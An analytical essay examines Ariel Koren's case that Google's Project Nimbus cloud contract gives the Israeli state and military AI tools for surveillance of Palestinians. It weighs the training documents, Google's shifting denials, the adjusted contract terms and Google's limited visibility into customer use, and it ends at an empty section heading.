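# Ariel Koren's case against Project Nimbus as surveillance and military AI

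## The Nimbus contract and Koren's campaign against it

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract, announced in 2021, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli state, including its military. Ariel Koren, a marketing manager at Google, became its most visible opponent inside the company. She argued that the contract would give Israel machine-learning tools for surveilling Palestinians, and she resigned in August 2022 after a long dispute with Google. A month before she left, the news site The Intercept published Google training documents describing some of those tools. Google has replied that the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads.

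### How a cloud platform works

A cloud platform is computing power, storage and ready-made software that a customer rents from a provider and uses for its own purposes. The provider owns the buildings and machines. The customer uploads data and either writes its own programs or uses the provider's, which may range from a database to a service that labels photographs. Engineers call any job the customer runs a workload, whether it is payroll or the analysis of drone footage.

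Israeli ministries have run ordinary workloads on Nimbus. *Fears Nimbus project may lack funding*, a December 2025 article in the Israeli business paper Globes, mentions a tax authority project that validates invoices and a system that scans bank and insurance records to check whether someone qualifies for welfare. Officials also used the platform to set up a system for war evacuees in fourteen days. These uses make it wrong to describe Nimbus as a purely military project, but they are not evidence about what an army unit does from a different account.

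Google and Amazon may not know what that unit is doing either. A cloud provider records usage for billing, such as hours of processing, gigabytes stored, and the number of times an account called a particular service. Its staff could see from these records that a customer had sent a million pictures to an image-labeling service, but not what the pictures showed or what anyone did with the labels. Customers can also encrypt their data, and business customers expect the provider's employees to stay out of it. "We don't have a lot of oversight into what cloud customers are doing," Jackie Kay, a research engineer at Google's DeepMind laboratory, told TIME magazine for its April 2024 article *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel*. She found the privacy reasons understandable but asked what assurance anyone had that customers weren't abusing the technology for military purposes.

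A provider still knows who signed the contract and which products it agreed to supply, and its staff can learn more when they train the customer's employees or answer their support requests. The claim that a provider can't see a customer's workloads is a fair description of the technology, but a weaker answer to the question of what the company expected when it signed.

### What Israel bought

Work on Nimbus began in 2019. According to the *Nimbus Tender* page of Israel's Government Procurement Administration, this office, part of the Finance Ministry, leads the project with several other bodies, including the Ministry of Defense and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). On April 21, 2021, the Finance Ministry announced that Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had won the main tender over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. According to Orbach (2021), in *Amazon's AWS and Google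 big winners*, the ministry said the services were for the government, "the defense system" (meaning the defense establishment) and other groups in the economy. The announcement therefore made public that the military would be among the users, but it did not say what the military would do with the platform.

The $1.2 billion (4 billion shekel) project had four tenders, according to Solomon's *Google, AWS win $1.2 billion Israel tender for cloud services*. Google and Amazon won the tender for the cloud services, and the consultancy KPMG won another for planning the government's move to the cloud. Under a third, the ministry meant to hire dozens of smaller Israeli suppliers to help carry out the move. The fourth, for keeping cloud use efficient, was still being planned. Google and Amazon had to build data centers in Israel and keep the data in the country. Reports differ on the number of data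 centers. An October 2021 article in The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper, said Amazon was building three and Google one, while the Californian Jewish newspaper J. counted six in all.

The government signed with both companies the following month. Scheer (2021) reported in *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google* that officials expected to start moving data in about two months and that some data would stay off the cloud. The companies also promised purchases and industrial cooperation in Israel worth 20 percent of the contract. Nimbus is one part of Amazon's larger business in Israel. AWS (2026) says in a fact sheet that it plans to invest about $7.2 billion in its Israeli data-center region between 2023 and 2037, six times the announced value of the whole Nimbus contract.

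Nimbus took effect in July 2021 for seven years, according to Axios' *Group of Google workers wants an end to contract with Israeli government* (2022). Pearls and Irritations' *'No restrictions' and a secret 'wink'*, a repost of an investigation based on leaked Finance Ministry documents, adds that the parties can extend it. The first term lasts until mid-2028, and the contract is still in force in late 2026. In April 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained that neither Google nor Amazon had taken meaningful action on the risks it had raised about the contract, which it said includes the Ministry of Defense and the Israeli Security Agency. Israelnetz's *Google und Israel* (2026) reported that June that numerous Stanford graduates had walked out over the contract as Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, came on stage to address them.

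### Koren and the workers' letter

Koren was a product marketing manager at Google, not an engineer on Nimbus. She worked for Google for Education, which makes classroom tools, and led its marketing in Latin America, first from Mexico City and then from San Francisco. She took part in the dispute as an organizer. In 2020 she and Gabriel Schubiner, a Google software engineer, created Jewish Diaspora in Tech, a group for Jewish employees that became a center of opposition to the contract.

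The group formed after a dispute among Jewish staff. According to The Forward's *At Google, Jewish employees battling for influence clash over Israel*, Koren and others broke away from the "Jewglers," an employee group with about 2,800 members, after it protested a company donation to the Movement for Black Lives, which had accused the United States in its 2016 charter of complicity in a genocide of Palestinians. In May 2021, during an eleven-day war between Israel and militants in Gaza, the new group published a letter signed by about 600 people. The signers asked Google, among other things, to end contracts with institutions that support Israeli violations of Palestinian rights, naming the IDF as an example. Some Jewglers called the letter antisemitic. Koren and Schubiner later told J. that being Jewish better protected them from that charge, which was one reason they spoke for Palestinian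 colleagues who feared retribution.

Koren might therefore have opposed any contract with the Israeli military, whatever software it included. She and Schubiner both declined to tell J. whether they wanted Google and Amazon to divest from Israel beyond Nimbus. But her claims about Nimbus concern tools, contract terms and a customer's conduct, which other people can check without sharing her politics.

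The letter about Nimbus, which Koren and Schubiner helped write, appeared in The Guardian in October 2021. The letter said the technology "allows for further surveillance of and unlawful data collection on Palestinians" and would help Israel expand its settlements. It called on both companies to pull out of the contract and cut their ties with the Israeli military.

It is unclear how many workers supported the letter. According to the letter itself, more than 90 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed, figures that The Media Line's *Google, Amazon Employees Call to Cancel Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* repeated. Koren then told The Forward that over 600 Google workers had signed by October 22, and told J. that the total across both companies had passed 1,000. J. could not verify her figure because all but three of the signers stayed anonymous. Even if her Google figure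 was right, 600 people were less than half a percent of the 140,000 Google employed at the time. Fear of punishment may have kept the number down, as the organizers said, but the petition can't show that most workers agreed with it.

The October letter came nine months before The Intercept published the training documents, so Koren did not get her objection from them. (She later told Democracy Now!'s *No Tech for Apartheid* (2022) that she first spoke out in November 2021, but J. and The Forward had both quoted her by name in October.) Her argument in 2021 was about control. She told The Forward that the contract gave Google no say over which Israeli agency used the product or for what purpose, and that the military and the Israel Land Authority, which manages state land, would therefore probably use it in ways her group found problematic. One can make that argument without knowing anything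 about the software. A lack of control makes misuse easier, but it does not show that any misuse has occurred.

### The Maven precedent

The organizers had some reason to think a petition could work. Project Maven was a US Department of Defense contract for Google to build custom AI that would identify objects in drone footage. Schubiner told Democracy Now! that thousands of employees signed petitions against it and that a team of engineers close to the project threatened to stop work. Google dropped the contract in 2018 and published its AI Principles, which included pledges on weapons and surveillance.

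Workers had less leverage over Nimbus than over Maven. Maven was a custom job with a stated military purpose, so the engineers Google needed for it could refuse, and everyone knew what they were refusing. Much of what a cloud customer rents already exists and serves thousands of other customers. An engineer who improves Google's image-labeling service improves it for both a supermarket chain and the Israeli state, and can hardly withhold the work from just one of them. Schubiner told J., "I don't know if the demand to drop Nimbus is fully achievable," but he hoped the letter would at least push the companies toward more transparency.

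### The dispute over her job

The Los Angeles Times' *A worker objected to Google’s Israel military contract* (2022) reports that in early November 2021, about a month after the letter, Koren's manager told her that her role was moving to São Paulo and that she had 17 business days to agree to move or lose the position. The manager said the team's business in Brazil had been growing. Koren answered that nobody had raised Brazil with her before, that her team worked largely remotely, and that Google was retaliating against her for opposing Nimbus. She complained to the company and to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles charges of unfair labor practices. Google investigated and found no retaliation. The board dismissed her case for insufficient evidence, according to Jordan News' *Google employee who played key role in protest of contract with Israel*, a reprint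 of a New York Times report. Koren objected that Google had not let the board speak with her manager, while the company called the move purely a business decision. She never had to go, because the São Paulo office allowed remote work, according to Botros's *Google worker who opposed contract with Israel quits* (2022). Koren went on leave in February 2022, did not return to work, and announced her resignation on August 30.

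By then more than 700 colleagues had signed a petition that accused Google of retaliating against her. That number is sometimes cited alongside the signatures on the Nimbus letter, but an employee could object to Google's treatment of Koren without having a view on cloud contracts. Her resignation letter also combines the two subjects. Al Jazeera's *Google employee resigns saying company ‘silences Palestinians’* (2022) quotes the letter's headline, which charges Google with "Complicity in Israeli Apartheid," and passages in which she accuses the company of silencing Palestinian employees and their supporters to protect its business with the Israeli government and military.

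The campaign continued after Koren left Google. She and Schubiner were by then leading figures in No Tech for Apartheid, which scheduled a day of action for September 8, 2022, outside Google and Amazon offices in San Francisco, Seattle and New York. In April 2024 the campaign held sit-ins of nearly ten hours at Google offices in New York and California. Police arrested nine people, and Google fired 28 employees, as Fortune (2024) reported.

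Whether Google retaliated against Koren does not settle whether she was right about Nimbus, and the labor board had no reason to investigate surveillance in the West Bank. If Google did punish her for speaking, that would show that it dislikes public criticism from its staff, but her criticism could still be mistaken. The Israeli military could also be using the platform as she feared even if the São Paulo order was an ordinary business decision, as Google maintains.

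Koren's case depends on three factual questions: what the tools Google and Amazon supply can do; what the contract allows the Israeli state to do with them, and whether the companies can stop it; and what the Israeli military has done with them since 2021.

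## Koren's argument and the training documents behind it

Koren never set out her case against Nimbus formally, but her resignation letter and her statements to the press contain this argument:

1. Israel already conducts surveillance of Palestinians on a large scale and violates their rights in doing so.
2. Nimbus gives the Israeli state, including its military, AI tools that could widen this surveillance.
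3. Google has not disclosed the scope of the contract or any safeguard against such use.
4. Supplying the tools on these terms breaks Google's own AI Principles.
5. Google should therefore withdraw from Nimbus.

Koren worded her claim about the tools cautiously. In her resignation letter, quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Worker Claims She Was Forced to Resign After Speaking Out*, she wrote that they had "the potential to expand Israel's pattern of surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses. That could be true even if the military had never used a Google product. Her complaint about disclosure comes from an email she sent for The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022), in which she wrote that Google had not given its staff "any details at all about the scope of the Project Nimbus contract." She also asked how Google could supply Israel's government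 and military while keeping its ethical commitments to employees and the public.

Koren's demand that Google abandon a contract of this size over potential harm is strongest if read as an argument about the burden of proof. A supplier can normally refuse a sale without proof that it will do harm. If the customer has a record of abuse and the supplier can't see how the product is used after the sale, it is reasonable to expect the supplier to explain why the sale is safe. Koren complained that Google had given no such explanation.

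In November 2022, Koren told The Electronic Intifada (2022), a pro-Palestinian news site, that Google shouldn't contract with governments and militaries that violate human rights, whatever the details of the contract. The training documents are relevant only to her argument about surveillance, not to this broader objection.

Koren did not argue that Google's software would help Israel choose targets. An anonymous Google worker told The Intercept that "object recognition is useful for targeting." Koren made no such claim in her email, in the passages of her resignation letter that the press quoted, or in the November interview, where the host said that data would guide attacks on Gaza and Koren spoke of Google profiting from "fueling this military violence." She came closest in the workers' letter of October 2021. Mondoweiss' *Google worker who protested Israel contract says she was forced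 to quit* quotes a passage from it alleging that the companies' products "are used to" deny Palestinians their rights and attack them in Gaza. This alleges actual use, a stronger claim than her later wording, but the passage names no product and does not mention targeting.

Reporting independent of Google's slides supports the claim about existing surveillance. In November 2021 the Washington Post reported on Blue Wolf, an Israeli army system that lets a soldier photograph a Palestinian with a smartphone and search for the face in an army database. *Is Google Actually Selling Facial Recognition to Israel?*, from the identity technology trade publication ID Tech Wire, summarizes the Post's findings. The army had been rolling out Blue Wolf since 2019, and a former soldier called it the army's "Facebook for Palestinians." It was a pared-down version of Wolf Pack, a restricted system with profiles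 of virtually every Palestinian in the West Bank. Koren's email relied on Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International for the claim that Israel violates Palestinians' rights. Both organizations have accused Israel of apartheid. Israel rejects the accusation.

### The training portal

Jack Poulson, a former Google research scientist who runs the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, found the address of a training website in Israeli contracting documents and passed it to The Intercept. Google had set up the site for Nimbus users, but anyone with the address could open it. It held slides, videos and recorded webinars about Google Cloud Platform's machine-learning tools, and The Intercept's reporters concluded that Israel was getting the full suite.

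Some of the slides carried a symbol that merged Google's logo with the Israeli flag, but most of the material appeared to be what Google shows cloud customers everywhere. It didn't specify how Israel would use Nimbus, and a month later Botros still described the uses as unclear. The most direct link to the military was a mention of online courses on Coursera for particular government agencies, with the Ministry of Defense as the example. This suggests that Google expected defense staff to learn the platform, but it doesn't show whether they would use it for image analysis or for ordinary office work.

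### From a photograph to an output

The slides about images describe Cloud Vision, a model Google has pre-trained, so a customer only has to send it pictures. Suppose a camera at a road junction photographs two pedestrians and a van, and the customer's program sends the picture to Cloud Vision. For each face, the service returns the coordinates of a box around it, the positions of features such as the eyes and mouth, and a confidence score. It also returns labels for the scene, perhaps "van" and "street," and any text it can read, such as the van's license plate.

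This output contains no names. Google trained the face-detection model to separate faces from everything else in a picture, and it doesn't distinguish one person from another. To identify the pedestrians, the customer needs face recognition, which takes a second model and a database. The second model turns each face into a list of several hundred numbers, and its developers train it to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person. The software then measures the distance between a pedestrian's list and every list in the database. If the closest one falls within a chosen threshold, the software suggests that person as a match.

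Such a search can easily produce wrong suggestions when the database is large. If the software wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of strangers, a search through two million faces will return about 20 wrong people.

Face detection is usually the first step in facial recognition, because the software has to find a face before it can compare it with others. But Google had limited Cloud Vision to that step, as The Intercept reported. The service can also read license plates, though, and a government can then look up the owner's name in the vehicle registry without recognizing anybody's face.

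Image labeling lets an analyst find every picture of a van in a collection of a million. Object tracking follows the van from one video frame to the next and records its path. Neither identifies people, but both save labor, which matters because a surveillance agency can often record far more footage than its staff can watch. The anonymous worker who mentioned targeting also said that an AI can comb through surveillance feeds in a way that a human can't.

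AutoML raises a harder problem because the customer decides what the model detects. For example, a planning authority might have 20,000 aerial photographs of villages, each labeled by its officials as showing new construction or not. After the authority uploads the labeled photographs, AutoML sets some aside and uses the rest to adjust a model until its predictions match the labels. It then tests the model on the photographs it set aside and reports how often the predictions were correct. The authority could then use the model to find new buildings, either to plan sewers or to pick homes for demolition, without anyone at Google having to know which.

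A customer could use this procedure to get around the limit on faces, at least on a small scale. If a security agency had fifty photographs of each of a hundred wanted men, it could use their names as the labels, and the trained model would identify any of them in a new photograph. This would be a poor substitute for Blue Wolf, because each additional person would require more photographs and another round of training, and the model might misidentify a passerby as one of the hundred. The training documents contain no evidence that any Israeli agency did this, but they show that Google offered a government with large surveillance databases a convenient way to train models on its own data.

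According to one presentation, customers can download their AutoML models for edge deployment. A copy on a soldier's phone can then run without connecting to Google, and its use doesn't leave even a billing record. Liz O'Sullivan, who headed the AI auditing startup Parity, told The Intercept that body cameras, traffic cameras and phones could all become surveillance machines this way and that Google "may not even know it's happening."

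### Emotions and lies

Sentiment analysis software scores a text from negative to positive. It is an ordinary commercial product that companies use on customer reviews. The slides also advertised detecting emotions in faces, which is much more doubtful.

Cloud Vision did poorly in Google's own demonstration. A presenter ran it on a photograph of the giant, grinning face that forms the entrance to Luna Park, an amusement park in Sydney. The software rated the face "very unlikely" to show any of the emotions on its list. It labeled the scene a "place of worship" with 83 percent confidence, a "Hindu Temple" with 74 percent and an amusement park with only 64 percent. (Each label is scored separately, so the scores needn't add up to 100.) A sculpture is a strange test for software meant for human faces, and one slide can't establish an error rate. Image models have also improved greatly since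 2022, so these scores don't show how well the software Israel can rent today would perform.

The scientific objection to emotion detection would apply to a much better model too. People smile when embarrassed, frown when concentrating, and may keep a straight face when terrified, such as at a checkpoint. Software can therefore identify a smile correctly and still be wrong about the feeling behind it. More training data won't necessarily fix this, because the labels usually come from people looking at the same faces. A model trained on pictures that reviewers marked "angry" learns what looks angry to the reviewers. In June 2022, a month before the Nimbus documents came out, Microsoft announced that it would stop offering emotion detection on its cloud platform, citing the lack of a scientific basis.

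During one Nimbus webinar, an attendee asked whether the platform could process data to determine if a person was lying. The Google engineer replied, apparently joking, "I'm a bit scared to answer that question," and then said that in principle it could. A second Google representative said that a customer with "the right data" could train a model to estimate the likelihood that a person was lying from the sound of their voice. The representative added that this would take a tremendous amount of data, but that Nimbus offered the computing power for it.

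Training such a model requires many recordings of people known to be lying or telling the truth, but hardly any suitable ones exist. Volunteers told to lie in a laboratory have little to lose, unlike detainees. Recordings of real interrogations are often labeled only with the interrogator's opinion, so the model would learn to repeat that opinion. More computing power solves neither problem. A Google worker who reviewed the exchange told The Intercept that the answer should have been no. Andrew McStay, who heads the Emotional AI Lab at Bangor University in Wales, said that any technology built on this field would "automate unreliability."

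This part of the evidence doesn't fit Koren's argument well. An army learns nothing new about Palestinians from an emotion detector that doesn't work, so the detector hardly expands surveillance the way a working tool would. But it could still hurt people, if a soldier detained someone because a program had rated their voice as deceptive.

### One page in a generic deck

ID Tech Wire published the main objection to this argument in September 2022, a few weeks after Koren resigned. Its writer followed the links in the original report and found that the evidence about face analysis seemed to rest on page 100 of a 179-page slide deck called "Welcome to Cloud OnBoard." The page lists what Cloud Vision can do for any customer. The writer also asked why one of the world's most technologically sophisticated militaries would need Google's face detection when it already had Blue Wolf. Israel had previously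 gone to biometrics specialists for face recognition. The writer called the claims that Google or Amazon was providing AI to the Israeli military "spurious," and suggested that protesters invoked face recognition because it makes any project sound more sinister.

The objection is right about face recognition. A list of generic features is no evidence that Google built Israel a system for identifying Palestinians, and people do confuse face detection with face recognition. The Tower Pulse, a school newspaper that later interviewed Koren, listed face recognition among the Nimbus technologies, though in its own words rather than hers. But the original report distinguished between the two, so the objection is stronger against careless retellings than against the report.

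The article also never mentions AutoML, the point on which the critics' reply is strongest. Their concern is general tools and custom training. A standard product can be used for surveillance. For example, in 2020 US Customs and Border Protection chose Google Cloud to process imagery from its border surveillance towers, citing the same AI tools. Blue Wolf can support either side, since it suggests that the army didn't need Google to recognize faces but also shows that the army had the sort of data that makes custom training valuable. Damini Satija, who led Amnesty International's Algorithmic Accountability Lab, argued that the option to train systems on Israel's existing surveillance data made the risks worse.

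ID Tech Wire was more careful than its word "spurious" suggests. It granted that the deck couldn't rule out military use, and that Nimbus might yet deliver biometric services to the military, though probably not from Google. (Amazon's Rekognition does recognize faces.)

The documents support Koren's claim that the tools had the potential to expand surveillance, but not much more. They show what Google offered to Israeli government users. They don't show that any military unit used the tools, or how much Google added to what the army could already do. The addition may have been modest in 2022, when free software for training image models was widely available and Israel had plenty of engineers who could use it. Google could mainly add convenience and enormous computing power, which matters more to an agency with millions of images than to one with a few thousand. Koren's conclusion that Google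 should withdraw therefore needs other support, either the view that Google had to show the sale was safe or Google's own promises.

### The promise Google withdrew

In the 2018 post setting out its AI Principles, Google said it would not pursue technology that gathers or uses information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms." It also ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. In the same post, Google said it would keep working with militaries in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. A contract that included the Israeli military therefore didn't automatically break the Principles. Koren also had to claim that Google was supplying AI for surveillance that violated those norms.

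The Principles left room to argue about that. Google promised to weigh the likely uses of its technology, including how easily a customer could adapt it to a harmful use, which favors Koren. But it would also consider whether the technology was generally available and whether Google was providing general-purpose tools or custom solutions, and Nimbus looks better by those standards. One Google employee told The Intercept that the company read the rules so narrowly that they didn't apply to governments buying cloud services. Schubiner likewise told Democracy Now! that Google treated cloud contracts as neutral technology outside the Principles. If they were right, Google's reading is hard to reconcile with its promise to evaluate likely uses. Still, Google could have evaluated Nimbus honestly and approved it anyway. Koren had good grounds to ask whether Google had done such an evaluation, but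 she couldn't show that the contract broke the rules.

In February 2025 Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance (Fortune, 2025). Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025). James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. They believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that, among other things, "supports national security." Google would also consider whether a job required custom development or relied on widely available technology.

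The post did not mention the deleted pledges. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that the post's closest reference to them was a vague line about pursuing AI responsibly. Several hundred employees signed a petition to reverse the decision, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*.

Koren's appeal to the Principles is therefore much weaker as an argument about the present. Google can't be breaking a surveillance pledge it no longer makes. The charge still applies to the years from 2021 to early 2025, though it is contested. Google still commits to international law and human rights, but in terms broad enough for the company and its critics to read very differently. The moral part of her argument never depended on a corporate promise. If it is wrong to give a state the means to abuse people, it is wrong whether or not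 a company has pledged not to. Staff opposition has also continued since Google dropped the pledges. In October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, as Biddle reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

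## Google's reply and what the contract allows

Google has defended Nimbus mainly as an ordinary sale of its commercial cloud platform. It says ministries such as finance, health care, transportation and education rent the same services as any business and agree to Google Cloud's terms of service and acceptable use policy. Under those terms, customers may not violate other people's legal rights, use the platform for "invasive" purposes, or do anything with it that can cause death or serious harm. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has also said that he sees the company as a partner to like-minded democratic governments, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED.

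General-purpose facial recognition drew the most alarm, but Google spokesperson Shannon Newberry also said the company doesn't make it commercially available, according to Bloomberg's *Google Workers Protest $1.2 Billion Israeli Contract* (2022). Her statement is consistent with the limit on Cloud Vision, though it doesn't resolve the worry about custom models trained with AutoML.

If everything Google says is accurate, it has a good reply to Koren. An agency that used Nimbus to abuse Palestinians would be breaking its agreement with Google, and Google could suspend the agency's account. But the reply works only if the published terms apply to Israel and Google can enforce them.

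### The wording of the denial

Google declined to comment when the training documents came out in July 2022, according to *Google allegedly offers to augment Israel’s ability to surveil people* (Biddle, 2022). Newberry's statement offering this defense appeared on September 1, more than five weeks later and two days after Koren announced her resignation.

The following week, Atle Erlingsson of Google Cloud's communications team accused protesters of misrepresenting the contract and gave a different version of the denial, reported in Field's *Google, Amazon face new protests over contract with Israeli government and military*. A spokesperson sent Gizmodo almost the same words for *Google and Amazon Workers Fill Streets to Protest Israel's 'Project Nimbus'*, adding that Google had said so "many times." OPB's *Google worker says the company is 'silencing our voices'* carried a third version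 on April 19, 2024. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, restated the denial in his own words to employees that October.

| Speaker and date | What the work was "not directed" at | Military work that still fits |
|---|---|---|
| Newberry, September 1, 2022 | "highly sensitive or classified workloads" | Anything unclassified and not highly sensitive |
| Erlingsson, September 2022 | "highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services" | The same, plus secret work unrelated to weapons or intelligence services |
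| Spokespeople, from April 2024 | "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services" | Unclassified, less sensitive work unrelated to weapons or intelligence services |
| Walker, October 30, 2024 | "specific military classified sensitive information" | Unclassified work |

The wordings differ in which military work they exclude. Newberry's would rule out a secret army personnel file kept on the platform, but Erlingsson's wouldn't, because the file has little to do with weapons or intelligence. The April 2024 wording is ambiguous about the file, since its closing phrase about weapons and intelligence may apply to all three categories or only to the last. It would rule out a routine, unclassified inventory of missile parts, which neither 2022 wording does, because the added "or" makes weapons-related military work a separate category. None of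 the wordings would rule out the army's unclassified payroll.

The added "or" was almost certainly deliberate. Google's spokespeople used it again in May 2024, and it still appeared that December in a New York Times report that the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reprinted. Google was therefore denying more about weapons than it had in 2022.

None of the versions states that the military doesn't use Nimbus. "Not directed at" describes the purpose for which Google offers the platform, so the phrase can be true even if the military uses it. Erlingsson acknowledged that the Israeli military would have access to Google's technology under the contract.

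### Military customers

Israel's Finance Ministry had named the defense establishment as a user when it announced the contract. Under a June 2022 government paper, which WIRED reported in July 2024, the Ministry of Defense and the IDF got their own digital marketplace, an app store where cloud customers get other companies' software for the platform. The paper suggests that officials expected the military to run a good deal of software on Nimbus, but it doesn't indicate which programs. Google answered WIRED with its statement about ministries that accept its terms.

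TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* gives firmer evidence of a working relationship. By March 2024 the ministry had its own "landing zone," a secure entry point through which it could store and process data on Google's machines and access Google's AI services. Under a draft contract dated March 27, Google would charge more than $1 million for consulting work, expected to take a year, to open the landing zone to "multiple units." Google gave the ministry a 15 percent discount because of Nimbus. The copy TIME saw was unsigned, but a Google employee had written in a comment on it that the parties would sign offline because it was "an Israel/Nimbus deal."

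The draft doesn't show what the units wanted to do, and TIME noted that there was no evidence that Google Cloud was part of targeting. Google declined to comment on the contract. Days earlier, it had told TIME that Nimbus was for ministries "such as finance, healthcare, transportation, and education." The list isn't false, because "such as" allows for other ministries, but few readers would have guessed from it that the Ministry of Defense was also a customer.

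The following month, The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) drew on a 63-page Israeli procurement document that lists the bodies that must buy cloud services through Nimbus. The list includes the Bank of Israel, the airports authority and two state-owned arms makers, Rafael Advanced Defense Systems and Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). Rafael makes the Spike missile, and IAI makes the Heron drone, which often carries Spike missiles. Neither company has to use cloud services, but if one does, it must buy them from Google or Amazon unless two government committees grant an exemption.

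This ties Nimbus to the arms trade less closely than it may seem to. The document doesn't show what the firms bought or from whom, and Rafael announced in 2023 that it was moving some "unclassified" work to Amazon, not Google. An arms maker could also use cloud services for invoices and payslips, like any other company. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that war depends on such wider infrastructure, so supplying it to arms makers arguably implicates Google, however indirectly. By that standard, though, the firms' electricity supplier would be implicated too. The argument is more persuasive for a service that improves a weapon's design or operation than for one that stores invoices, and the document doesn't show which kind the firms use.

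Google's spokesperson Anna Kowalczyk answered with the 2024 denial and declined to answer specific questions. She added that Google would not design or deploy AI applications as weapons or for mass surveillance. The promise covered Google's own conduct but not its customers', and Google deleted the corresponding pledges from its AI Principles nine months later.

In May 2025, The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* made public internal Google papers that give more detail on the military's place in the contract. Staff noted that Nimbus would include unclassified workloads from the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service. Classified work would go to a separate contract code-named Natrolite. Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its part in Natrolite.

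These papers support Google's statement that Nimbus isn't meant for classified work, but they also confirm that the military and a security service use it, as Koren had maintained from the start. In 2021 she also predicted that the Israel Land Authority, which allocates land in the occupied West Bank and elsewhere, would use the platform. The Intercept lists the agency as a confirmed customer.

An unclassified workload can still be harmful, because classification measures how secret information is, not what someone can do with it. A security agency could leave street-camera footage unclassified and still use it to track passersby. Nimbus covers military users, and Google's carefully worded denial excludes only some of the things they might do.

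### The terms that apply

Google's claim that Israel accepted its ordinary terms is less well supported. *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (The Intercept, 2024) quotes a rule for buying cloud services from the same procurement document that lists the arms makers: "The Adjusted Terms of Service are the only terms that shall apply." The Israeli state had rewritten both companies' service agreements, and it may make "any use of any service" in their catalogs. A separate document on the marketplace rules out "permitted use" restrictions on the software there and lets agencies move even vital, highly sensitive systems onto the service. The rules therefore allow some of the workloads that Google says the contract is not directed at, but they don't show that any agency has put such a system on Nimbus.

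The Finance Ministry treats the adjusted terms as confidential, so it is unknown how far they depart from the published ones. They may keep many of Google's prohibitions. Google could also argue that adjusted terms are still its terms, but its spokespeople linked to the public versions when they gave the statement to WIRED and TIME in the summer of 2024, and Walker assured staff in October that everything on Google's public cloud was subject to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Anyone who found the procurement document on the Israeli government's public contracting portal could have learned that different terms applied, but not what they were.

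In December 2020, before the bid, Google lawyer Edward du Boulay warned executives that the company would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government." He wrote that Israel would be able to impose changes on its own, and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted uses. Erlingsson declined to discuss the adjusted terms with The Intercept, replying that Google had been "very clear" about the contract and the policies that govern it, and that nothing had changed.

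### What Google can see

Google staff assessed the deal in a confidential report in January 2021, three months before the company won the tender. They estimated that an Israeli data center could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027 from the military, banks and other companies. They also warned that customers could use Google's services to facilitate human rights violations, "including Israeli activity in the West Bank."

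The usual remedies for that risk are monitoring for abuse and enforcing the terms of service, but the report predicted problems with both. Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software. It could not restrict which services and information the government moved to the cloud, and the report names the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet. Customers could use the services for any purpose that didn't break the laws that applied to them, and Israel would have exclusive jurisdiction. Koren made much the same complaint about control nine months later, while the report was still confidential.

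Google had hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to vet the deal. The consultancy advised Google to withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military, but it is hard to see how Google could have done so under a contract that let the customer choose from the whole catalog. The consultancy also recommended that Google get additional assurances against abuse, and it is unclear whether Israel gave any.

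The risk assessment was written before the contract to imagine what might go wrong, so it can't prove what Google finally signed. But a second internal report, written after Google won the contract, is no more reassuring. It said that any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the way "most advantageous to the customer." It also saw a "relatively low risk" that Israel would break the acceptable use policy, because a government shouldn't be posting harmful content itself. That makes sense if the policy is mainly meant to stop viruses and illegal images. But the policy then offers little protection to a Palestinian under government surveillance, since an agency can watch someone without posting anything.

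The internal papers describe a "Classified Team" of Israeli staff with security clearances, who would receive information from the state that they could not share with Google and take part in joint drills with Israeli security agencies. Google's staff noted that the company offered no other country such an arrangement. The team may exist only to protect the data centers from attack, but if a member learned in confidence that the army was misusing the platform, the secrecy rules could prevent that person from telling the managers who would have to act.

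Even "very limited" visibility gives Google some information about its military customer. The draft contract with the Ministry of Defense called for Google's consultants to help design the ministry's setup, and Google employees handled the IDF's requests for AI tools in the first weeks of the Gaza war, according to Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Worked Directly With Israel's Military On AI Tools*. Google could therefore know which products the military wanted, but perhaps not what the military did with them afterward, especially if it had downloaded a model.

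Google says that it follows the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard under which companies should assess the harm their products may do and act on what they find. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that Google's acknowledged inability to do this amounted to "a blank check" for the Israeli military. In 2025 the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, opposed a shareholder proposal for an independent audit of how Google checks military and surveillance uses, pointing to its existing oversight. In response to the internal papers, Google only repeated its 2024 statement word for word. Google has also repeatedly promised to answer EFF's questions about Nimbus, while Amazon has ignored the group's letters.

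### The ban on cutting Israel off

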